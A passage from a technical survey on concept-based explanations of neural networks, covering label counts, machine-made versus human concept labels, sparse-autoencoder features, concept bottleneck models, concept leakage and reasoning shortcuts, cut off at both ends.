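| 52,500 (75%) | 89.4% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 95.9% | 64% |
| 70,000 (100%) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 72% |

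Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties are easy to learn and surface properties need more data. Material, a surface property, does not fit this pattern, since its accuracy was 83.6% with 700 labelled images. The number of values a property can take may matter more. CLEVR has two sizes and two materials but eight colours, so guessing gives 50% accuracy for size and material and 12.5% for colour.

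They then passed the predicted concepts to a program that searches for logical rules. It found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" even with 700 labelled images, but needed around 17,500 to find a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It could not find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 17,500 images, but could with 52,500. The harder rules require several concepts, including position, to be predicted correctly at once, and the last column shows how quickly small errors multiply. Each image contains up to ten objects, each with its own set of labels, so 700 images can include thousands of labelled objects.

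A built-in assumption helped when labels were scarce but became a restriction when they were plentiful. On photographs of skin lesions, Tiwari and colleagues compared using one slot for the whole image with using two, intended for the lesion and the background. With 1% of the labels, using two slots raised diagnostic accuracy from 49.5% to 67.7%. With 75%, it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 76.5%.

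### One concept at a time in language models

Recent experiments on language models mostly look for a separate direction for each concept, as TCAV does, so they also indicate how many examples a concept activation vector needs.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 short texts per concept, half of which expressed it. A language model wrote the positive examples, which kept the cost below a cent per concept. The benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One of the simplest methods they tested subtracts one average from another:

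v = (average M for texts with the concept) − (average M for texts without it)

The detector multiplies M by v at every token and takes the highest value. The test texts included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. This difference-in-means detector was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

A weakness of the comparison is that Wu and colleagues took their concepts from machine-written descriptions of the autoencoders' features. If a description is wrong, the feature fails a test on a concept it never represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with tags that people had attached to Stack Exchange posts. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and matched each feature to the tags it best predicted.

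Jørgensen and Hansen then tested steering, which means changing M so that the model brings a concept into its text. With the new names, sparse-autoencoder features performed almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but worse than asking the model to mention the concept. This is evidence that poor names caused part of the earlier failure. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result applies only to concepts that have a good feature. A feature that steers well also may not be a good detector.

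If sparse-autoencoder features already match human concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, with 2 to 1,024 training examples. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus the sparse-autoencoder probes. On each task, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples.

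Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes gave no average improvement at any training-set size, nor did it help when one class made up as little as 5% of the examples. When labels were randomly flipped, which makes validation data unreliable, the researchers compared a single sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. They acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might save few labels, because ordinary linear probes already work well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the practical value of these features than about whether they are real.

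Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues show that a detector can do well on an accuracy test without detecting the intended concept. They score detectors by the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it responds to the English words. Another feature scored 0.82 at separating machine-written from human text, but it responds mostly to punctuation, and the machine-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe trained on the same data also responded most to punctuation, so the problem was in the examples. More labels from the same collection would have made the measured accuracy more precise without revealing the mistake.

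### Which examples and which concepts

The choice of images to label can change an explanation as much as the number of labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same models with different probe datasets (the labelled collections from which an explainer learns its concepts) and got very different explanations. Readers therefore need to know which images were labelled as well as how many.

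Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, a detector for a bird's wing pattern might be less reliable than the network's prediction of the species. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This would reduce the labelling, but it could make the explanation incomplete by excluding a difficult concept that the network uses.

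In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, but existing methods use hundreds or even thousands. A shorter list need not lose much information. In the bird experiment, the 32 most important of the 112 concepts were enough to identify the species with over 96% accuracy, provided their values were correct. But a shorter list does little to improve the worst case, since 32 yes-or-no concepts still have about 4.3 billion combinations.

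### Comparison with the exponential worst case

The table lists the main counts. Each text used with the language models has a label for one concept, while each image usually has labels for several.

| Study | Model | Concepts | Labelled examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan and colleagues (2020) | Two shape classifiers | Shape; shape and scale | 100 | Extracted models matched 100.0% and 99.3% of outputs |
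| Kazhdan and colleagues (2020) | Bird classifier | 112 yes-or-no concepts | 3,000 | F1 of 86.3%; four or more errors in 25% of images |
| Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) | Classifiers of simple shapes | Properties of the shapes | 500 | Accuracy fell for concepts the task relied on less |
| Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) | Concept-based models and autoencoders | Properties of simple shapes | Almost 40% of the training set | Average accuracy above 60% |
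| Locatello and colleagues | Autoencoders | All properties in four image sets | 100 | Training with labels won 70.5% of comparisons |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Autoencoder with slots | Shape, colour, size, material, position | 700 to 70,000 | Colour accuracy from 21.8% to 91.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 500 per task, one at a time | 144 per concept | Difference in means among the best detectors |
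| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 (9B) | 113, one at a time | 2 to 1,024 per concept | No average gain from sparse-autoencoder features |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 (9B) | Forum tags | At least 50 posts per tag | Steering close to LoRA |

When there are many concepts, these counts are far below 2^ℓ. For the 112 bird concepts, 2^ℓ is about 5 × 10³³, and the explainer had 3,000 examples. But birds of the same species look much alike, so the number of common combinations is probably closer to 200, the number of species, than to 2^112. The 3,000 examples average fifteen per species, which would cover most of the common combinations.

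The language-model results are better evidence that real networks avoid the worst case. With an arbitrary reshuffling, detectors trained on 144 texts could only guess about a new text, because its combination of properties would almost certainly not have appeared in training. Since simple directions work on new texts, M must represent many concepts in a similar way across contexts. This evidence covers only the concepts researchers have tested, and a user's vocabulary may include others that a network stores less regularly.

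These label counts are only loosely comparable with 2^ℓ, which is the number needed to recover all the concepts together and be certain of the result. Most of these studies recover each concept separately and report an average. Fokkema and colleagues, who used 20 to 10,000 labels, did match all their concepts jointly, but they started with encoders trained to separate the variables.

High accuracy on every concept wouldn't show whether the map is aligned or invertible. Most of the studies don't change one concept while holding the others fixed or try to recover M from the extracted values. CME's agreement with the network's outputs partly checks for lost information, and it fell to 74.4% for the birds.

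A more direct test would leave whole combinations of concepts out of the labelled set. For example, an analyst could train detectors for "red", "square" and "large" on examples that include no large red squares, then test them on large red squares. The French sentences are a small test of this kind, and the "living room" feature failed it.

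## Can machine-made labels or discovered features replace the user's own labels?

At AxBench's price of under a cent per concept, an explainer could have thousands of machine-made labelled examples, and the user would only have to supply a list of words. Alternatively, an algorithm could find features in M without labels, and they would then only need to be named. In both cases, the meanings don't come from the person who will read the explanation.

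### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, so it can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used one called CLIP to attach named concepts to a trained network without any human concept labels. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. Their procedure has four steps:

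1. Ask the language model GPT-3 which features matter for recognising each class, what people commonly see around it and which broader categories it belongs to. Delete long names, near-copies of a class or of another concept, and concepts that score low in CLIP even on their best-matching images.
2. Run the training images through the network to record M, and through CLIP to get a score for every pair of image and concept.
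3. Train a linear map from M to the concept values, so that each value rises and falls across the images as CLIP's score does. The measure of agreement gives most weight to the images with extreme scores. Drop any concept whose agreement on fresh images is below 0.45.
4. Train a new last layer that predicts the class from the concepts, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

On ImageNet, the resulting model had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the 200 bird species, it had 211 concepts and was 74.3% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the original.

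The check in the third step compares the map with CLIP, not with human labels. If CLIP gives high scores for "necktie" to any man in a suit, the map can learn the same mistake and still pass. The new last layer also makes the result a different classifier. The layer's weights show how this new classifier decides, but the original network may have used M differently.

### How machine labels compare with people's

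In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked machine-made labels against the human or built-in labels of three datasets. They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (which finds the part of an image that a phrase describes) and LLaVA-Phi3 (a small model that answers questions about images). Each cell gives precision (the share of a labeller's detections that are correct), then recall (the share of true cases it finds), averaged over the concepts.

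| Labeller | Computer-drawn 3D shapes (42 concepts) | Celebrity faces (39) | Birds (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's labels came close to the human labels for birds. On the 3D shapes, LLaVA-Phi3's precision was no better than guessing, because only about one in eight of the concepts is present in any image. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the models' training images. They doubt that the models are unable to recognise colours and shapes.

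Larger models might do much better, as the researchers acknowledge. CLIP dates from 2021, and they chose LLaVA-Phi3 partly because it needs little compute. The figures therefore don't show how well the best models of 2026 could do.

These labellers did worse with specialist terms than with everyday words. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) added photographs of skin lesions, with seven lesion types as the concepts, and tested three concept bottlenecks built on CLIP or Grounding DINO. The three scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on the ranking measure that Kantamneni and colleagues also used, where guessing scores 0.5.

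A user would not notice bad labels from the quality of the final predictions. On the 3D shapes task of detecting a red pill-shaped object, the label-free bottleneck reached an F1 score of 0.96, almost as high as the 0.99 of a model trained on the true concept labels. But its disentanglement score, where 1 is best, was 0.28, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on true labels.

Leakage can explain how poor concepts support good answers. To measure it, the 2025 study ranked the concepts from least to most related to the answer, then trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the extracted values of the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the extracted values must contain information that the concept names do not cover. Leakage was averaged over lists of every length and scaled so that 1 is the worst case. On the faces, it was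 0.42 for LaBo, a bottleneck that uses CLIP's scores directly, 0.53 for the label-free method, 0.92 for a model trained on Grounding DINO's labels and 0.99 for one trained on LLaVA-Phi3's.

Human labels did not prevent leakage. The model trained on them had a leakage score of 0.41 on the faces, about the same as LaBo, and 0.10 on the birds, where no machine-labelled model scored above 0.02. The stronger evidence against machine labels comes from accuracy and disentanglement, on which the model trained on human labels did best across all three datasets.

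### Discovering features and naming them afterwards

Features taken from M itself, for instance by a sparse autoencoder, still need names. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) names single neurons automatically. Given a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, it finds the word whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activity across the images. Oikarinen and colleagues' third step turns this comparison into a training target.

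*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders. A language model with image input names the autoencoder's features and labels a selected subset of images with those names. A concept bottleneck then learns from these labels. The paper reports better concept predictions than earlier bottlenecks, and higher accuracy when each decision is limited to the same small number of concepts.

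Scoring a feature's name is harder than producing one. In one popular test, a model uses the name to predict where the feature is active. Li and colleagues found this test inconsistent, and its result also depends on which inputs the evaluator picks. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 for fire engines, 4 for tomatoes and 0 for most other things. Someone who looks only at the images with the highest values will call it "fire engine", though the feature may track the color red. The name will still pass a test that mixes fire engines with random pictures, since few random pictures contain a tomato.

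Another approach is a multiple-choice test. *Deciphering Personalization* (2025), which explains image generators that users have adapted to their own taste, had models describe the style of a set of pictures. A language model then had to pick the true style from a list, using only the description. With five options, it chose correctly every time, whether GPT-4o or Llama 3.2 Vision had written the description. With fifteen options, it chose correctly 93.3% of the time using GPT-4o's descriptions and 66.7% using Llama's. A naming score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many alternatives there were and how similar they were. The test was probably small, because every percentage is a multiple of one-fifteenth.

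People can name the concepts that a model discovers. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, trained a model to form its own concepts and asked 72 people 18 questions each. Participants chose the image that best represented a concept, spotted an intruder among images of one concept, and named a set of images. The researchers report that their concepts were more intuitive than those of rival methods. In an example with a junco, a small bird, they describe one concept as "eyes/beak". A reader can understand that name but can't tell from it whether the eyes or the beak mattered.

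### When can naming afterwards work?

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the condition. Naming afterwards succeeds only if the features already equal the human concepts, except that they may come in a different order and each may have its values translated. In symbols,

Ĥⱼ = tⱼ(Hᵢ)

where each feature j has its own concept i and the translation tⱼ is invertible.

The paper's example is a model that reads handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. Suppose it outputs 8 for every 4 and 4 for every 8, but reads the other digits correctly. The translation t swaps two values, so the analyst can correct every reading by swapping them back. Even if the model had shuffled all ten digits, one labelled example of each of nine digits would reveal the whole translation. But if the model outputs 6 for two different digits, renaming "6" cannot separate them, and the most accurate name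 is "one of these two digits".

An analyst can detect merging of this kind by comparing the number of values a model uses with the number it should use. With m possible combinations of concepts, of which the model ever predicts p, the measure is

collapse = 1 − p/m

A model that outputs only nine of the ten digits scores 0.1. The model that swaps 4 and 8 scores 0, so a score of 0 does not show that the names are right.

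When an extracted concept merges two digits, M may still distinguish them. To recover the distinction, the analyst must go back to M and train a new map, which requires labelled examples of both digits.

Mixing concepts also breaks the condition, even when no information is lost. For example, the first bit of the XOR code cannot be translated into a human concept on its own. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* argues that features are unlikely to satisfy the condition by chance, because it is hard to guarantee that a method recovers the underlying variables.

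The condition is strict because it requires every concept at once. A user who wants only "red" needs one good feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen's 50 best matches show that such features exist for some concepts. But a feature can also match the user's labels by chance. If an analyst compares 16,384 unrelated yes-or-no features with ten labelled examples, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all ten labels, so about 16 will match perfectly. With twenty labels, even one such chance match would be unlikely.

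### A general vocabulary and a particular user

Marconato and colleagues object that neither substitute can guarantee alignment with one specific person, and better labellers would not remove this objection. Labels from online sources or language models may lack a concept that the user needs, and they may blend several people's meanings of the same word. Crowd-workers have the same limits, and few of them can label medical images.

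The experiments on machine labels don't measure this problem, because their reference labels are general too. Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 measures its agreement with the bird dataset's annotators. The face dataset includes concepts such as "young" and "big lips", on which two careful people could easily disagree. Some of the apparent errors on faces may therefore be differences of opinion, and some labels counted as correct may be wrong for a given user.

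One reply is that an explanation can be useful without perfect alignment. Marconato and colleagues themselves suggest that one could set a maximum acceptable misalignment for each application, and that only some values of a concept may need to match. In a model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe, "red" needs to match the user's meaning, but "blue" doesn't.

This helps less as explanations get longer. Suppose the user and the explainer disagree about each concept on 5% of images, independently. An explanation that mentions three concepts then contains at least one disagreement 14% of the time. With thirty concepts, about as many as Oikarinen and colleagues allow per class, this rises to 79%.

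How much disagreement is tolerable also depends on where the disagreements fall, so a single percentage is not enough to specify it. If they concern apples between orange and red, the reader will hardly be misled. But if "red" appears in the explanation of "ripe" for every apple photographed on a red cloth, a reader who wants to know what the network responds to would get the wrong answer, even though the error rate could be the same 5%.

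Partial alignment is easier to put into practice. An analyst can run the explainer on unlabelled images, list the concepts that appear in the explanations, and ask the user to label only those. This works well for a narrow task such as the apples. But the list comes from the explainer whose quality is in doubt, so the user will never be asked to label a concept that the explainer wrongly ignores.

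### Making a few personal labels go further

Marconato and colleagues suggest training the explainer on general labels first and then adjusting it with a few labels from the user. They expect this to save effort as long as the general labels contain most of the information needed for the user's concepts. For example, a user whose "red" extends slightly into orange only has to shift the boundary between the two colours, but labels for colours and shapes are little help to a physician who needs the concept "intraepithelial".

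The earlier estimate was that fitting a linear concept with noisy labels takes about ten examples per number, or roughly 7,700 examples for an M of 768 numbers. If the user's concept is instead a weighted sum of 20 general concept scores, the same rough rule gives about 200 examples.

The 2026 study by Debole and colleagues is the closest measured case. It discards CLIP's labels but keeps CLIP's representation, on the idea that the model may mislabel single images and still place similar images near each other. A Gaussian process then spreads the human labels to nearby images. The influence of a labelled image a on another image b depends on the distance between their representations:

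K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

During training, the method learns α, the overall scale, and ρ, which controls how far a label's influence extends. The exponential part is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ, so the method gives high uncertainty for images far from any labelled one.

The researchers began with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. They also replaced CLIP with DINOv3, a vision network that learns without human labels. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

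| Images | Ordinary concept model, all training images labelled | Ordinary concept model, 340 labelled | Best machine-labelled model | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 | Gaussian process on DINOv3, 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Faces | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

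Human labels for a few hundred examples worked better than machine labels on all four datasets. For the bird dataset, labeling 340 images with 112 concepts each requires at most 38,080 answers, compared with 537,600 for the full training set. At five seconds per answer, that takes 53 hours instead of about 750.

Using fewer labels worked less well for disentanglement. On the faces, the Gaussian process scored 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3, while the model with all the labels scored 0.75. Its detectors were fairly accurate, but their outputs still mixed several concepts. With DINOv3, an ordinary linear probe did at least as well as the Gaussian process on the faces and skin lesions.

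The DINOv3 results are encouraging for an analyst who has to explain a black box, because nobody designed that network's representation around a list of concepts. But the labels came from datasets, not from one user with an unusual vocabulary. The experiment shows how easily people can read concepts from a good representation, but because the predictions came from a new last layer, it leaves open whether an existing classifier uses those concepts.

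### Asking where alignment looks weakest

The explainer can save the user time by limiting its queries to doubtful concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest doing this with the interactive methods of Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) and Chauhan and colleagues (2023). They note that to find the least aligned concepts, the explainer must estimate alignment without a full set of labels, which was an open problem in 2023.

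Calibrated uncertainty is a partial answer. When a calibrated detector gives a concept an 80% probability, the concept is present about 80% of the time. The Gaussian process had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 (0 is best), compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the ordinary concept model with all the labels. Debole and colleagues used the Gaussian process's uncertainty to choose which concepts to ask about, and accuracy improved faster than with random choices.

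A second approach looks for disagreement between models, which requires no concept labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a method called bears, which trains five to ten concept extractors to solve the same task using different concepts. In the driving example, one extractor may treat pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their outputs gives a probability near 0.5 for both concepts, but all the extractors give similar outputs for green lights. The user should therefore label pedestrians and red lights first. In experiments, labelling the most uncertain concepts first corrected wrong meanings with fewer labels than standard methods needed, because the standard models assigned high confidence even to concepts they had confused.

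This method was designed for models with a known rule for deriving answers from concepts, and that rule forces the extractors to agree on some concepts. An analyst of a black box has no such rule, but could train several explainers on the same few labels and look for unlabelled images on which they differ.

Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes that extractors can agree even when other meanings would fit the task equally well. If all the explainers learned "young" from the same public labels, they may agree on every photograph and still use the word differently from the user, which only the user's own answers would reveal.

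## Is it cheaper to build the concepts into the model?

An explainer has to work with whatever representation the network's training produced. A developer who has not trained the network yet can collect concept labels first and make the network predict from the concepts, so nobody has to search M for "red" afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned this older idea into a general method in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

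### The bottleneck and its bill

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor computes one value per concept from the image, and a final predictor computes the output from those values alone. To build one, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to hold one number per concept, and adds the concept labels to the training loss. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

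- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and the final predictor to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the final predictor to the values it produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (output error) + λ · (total concept error). A small λ lets the network distort the concepts when that improves the output.

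In the bird model, the final predictor is a weighted sum, so the concept values and their weights reproduce each class score exactly, and no surrogate is needed. The explanation is exact only if the user sees the values that the final predictor receives. The sequential and joint models pass on graded scores, so a display that rounds them to "yes" or "no" hides part of what the prediction uses. The concept predictor is still an ordinary deep network, and the explanation doesn't show why that network predicted a curved beak.

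The bird photographs in several of the earlier experiments come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images. Annotators answered questions about 312 attributes for each image, or 3,677,856 answers in total. At five seconds per answer, that is about 5,100 hours. Koh and colleagues kept 112 attributes, which still leaves 1,320,256 answers. Because the answers were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every image of that species the same values. If most pictures of crows had the label "black wings", every picture of a crow was given that label.

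The vote leaves only 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate values. At the same pace, a bird expert could fill them in in about 31 hours without looking at any photographs. This time saving depends on the concept values being the same in every photograph of a species, which is not quite true.

The joint model classified the species correctly in 80.1% of the images, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Models trained independently or sequentially reached about 76%. On knee x-rays graded for arthritis, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the data.

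Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same concepts from the ordinary bird network with linear probes. The probes got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong. The probes' F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models. Kazhdan and colleagues' explainer later reached an F1 score of 0.86, so some of the gap probably came from the probes rather than the network.

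A bottleneck also lets a person correct a concept and see the prediction change. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per x-ray with the dataset's labels, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the predictions slightly worse, because the final predictor had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

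### Leakage despite full labels

Labelling every concept on every training image does not prevent concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about something else. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes. Suppose a developer trains a network to report shape and size, with labels for both on every image and every shape in the centre. The developer then freezes the network, moves the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner, and trains a new classifier to tell which corner is nearer from the "shape" and "size" values alone. The classifier does better than guessing, even though a shape's true form and size give no information about its position.

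More labels of the same kind would not help, because they specify what "size" should be only for centred shapes. Near the edge, the network's value can still vary with position. Mahinpei and colleagues had found the same effect with handwritten digits. After they trained detectors for 4 and 5, a classifier could use the two detectors' values to tell odd from even among the other eight digits.

Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage, measured as the gain in average log-likelihood over guessing, is at least the information that the concept values share with the answer and at most the information that the unnamed factors share with the answer. With two equally common corners, "shape" and "size" could leak at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

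They also prove that an aligned representation has no leakage. An aligned "size" value depends only on the true size and some independent noise, so moving the shape cannot change it. The test sets position independently of size, which makes every "size" value equally likely at both corners. Otherwise, a perfect size reading could predict the corner just because the large shapes happened to be in the top right. The proof also requires alignment on the images being tested, so a network aligned only for centred shapes can still leak at the edges.

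A leakage score of zero on one task doesn't establish alignment. Marconato and colleagues argue that zero leakage would mean the concepts contain no information about the unnamed factors, but the inequality they cite shows only the reverse, that concepts with no such information have zero leakage. For example, a "size" value that changes with a shape's vertical position contains information about that position, yet it leaks nothing in a task about left and right.

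### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in photographs. The majority-vote labels agree with the annotators' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because a bird's legs may be hidden or a female may lack the male's markings. Yet Koh and colleagues' models matched about 97% of the majority-vote labels. Annotators' mistakes explain part of this difference, but even the answers they were most certain of agreed with the labels only 84% of the time. The models probably recognise the species to some extent and predict the concepts typical of it. A network that did only this could get every concept label right.

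The labels for individual photographs contain much less information about the species than the majority-vote labels do. From them alone, the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The individual labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not an upper limit on accuracy. Kazhdan and colleagues' figure of 96.4% from true concept labels presumably relied on the majority-vote labels, whose 112 values nearly identify the species.

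Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the displayed concept scores account for the predictions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores and compared its accuracy with the model's. They tested both the ordinary bottleneck and a concept embedding model (CEM), which computes a list of numbers for each concept and predicts from those lists, but shows the user only one score per concept.

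| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | From the displayed scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Majority vote | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Majority vote | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck | Individual photographs | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Individual photographs | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

When CEM learned from labels for individual photographs, it was 15 points more accurate than its scores alone could support. A classifier that received the hidden lists closed this gap. An explanation based on CEM's scores is therefore not faithful even to the model's last step. The gaps for the ordinary bottleneck are small and may come from differences in training. Developers often round the scores to prevent leakage, but with majority-vote labels rounding removed almost none of it, because the rounded values still identify the species.

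Most of the information about the species came from outside the part of the image that a concept describes. When each detector could use the whole picture, a classifier could recover the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. When each score depended on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, species accuracy fell to 43%, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Training the patch-based model with the species loss as well raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

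Even the patch-based detectors often responded to the wrong part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the detectors for body, wing and tail relied mainly on the head. Training on individual photographs changed these figures to 59% and 46%. In CEM, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone who corrects "curved beak" in such a model may be changing a value that the final predictor uses as evidence of a species.

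*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines another leakage score, which measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. With this score, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer concept representations tend to leak more. These three scores come from one training run on concepts that an algorithm discovered, so the exact values mean little. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in synthetic experiments leakage depends heavily on the number of features and concepts, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

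*Measuring What Matters* reported its lowest score, 0.002, for an energy-based model called ECBM. That model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information into them. For the same reason, the concepts don't explain its predictions, even though they hardly leak.

### GlanceNets

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) presents a concept-based model designed to be aligned and to avoid leakage. The model is a variational autoencoder that divides its representation into concepts and opaque factors, which can hold details such as the background. The decoder receives both, but the final predictor receives only the concepts. Four terms in the loss train the network to reconstruct the image, predict the class, keep the representation close to a typical point for that class, and match the concept labels where they exist.

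Only some of the images need concept labels. The design relies on Locatello and colleagues' finding that a small share of labelled examples can be enough. Marconato and colleagues report that GlanceNets were as accurate as the best concept-based models of the time and better aligned. They later describe the number of labels as "moderate but non-trivial".

A GlanceNet gives no prediction for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it has learned only the digits 4 and 5. It rejects a 3 because the concept values are far from the typical points for both digits, and an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly. Rejecting such inputs avoids predictions based on leaking concepts but does not repair the concepts. The "size" value for a shape near the edge would still be wrong, but the user would not get an answer based on it.

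Marconato and colleagues noted in 2023 that their GlanceNets align concepts with the factors that generated the data, which may differ from the concepts of the person reading the explanation. They suggest collecting labels from that person, but expect this to work only if the concepts can change independently.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

If concept labels are expensive, a developer might train the bottleneck mainly on final answers and hope that the right concepts emerge. The model may instead learn a reasoning shortcut, a set of concepts that gives the best possible answers on the training data but has the wrong meanings. The driving model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights is an example. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) explains that if someone reused that model's concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may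 ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would no longer stop for pedestrians.

Researchers studied three systems that combine a neural network with a known rule. They trained the systems on the sums of two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits included. The systems learned shortcuts in 83% to 100% of the runs that gave nearly perfect answers. The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers forced each system to read the two digits separately, even though they provided no concept labels.

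The same restriction was not enough when training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table shows digit F1 scores in percent. The entropy penalty encourages a system to use all ten digits about equally often, and the reconstruction penalty encourages it to keep enough information to redraw the image.

| Added to the labels for the sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
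|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction penalty | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Concept labels and both penalties | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The systems scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums with nothing added, so their answers gave little sign that they were misclassifying nearly every digit. Concept labels alone barely helped two of the three. In theory, labeling every concept in every combination leaves only the correct meanings, but the developer wanted to avoid that expense.

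Concept labels helped more on real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. They raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its score for choosing the right actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A concept extractor trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3, so the action labels barely improved the concepts. Poor annotation was part of the problem, since many scenes lacked the labels needed to justify a left turn.

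A concept bottleneck model has to learn both its concepts and the rule for predicting labels from them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues expect these models to have the same problem when concept labels are scarce.

### Concepts that the network finds for itself

*FaCT* builds concepts into a network without labelling them. It places a sparse autoencoder between two layers and gives the later layers only the autoencoder's reconstruction of M. The network never uses what the autoencoder leaves out, so the reconstruction error is not a gap in the explanation, as it would be in an explainer.

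The other layers are of a type called B-cos. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes
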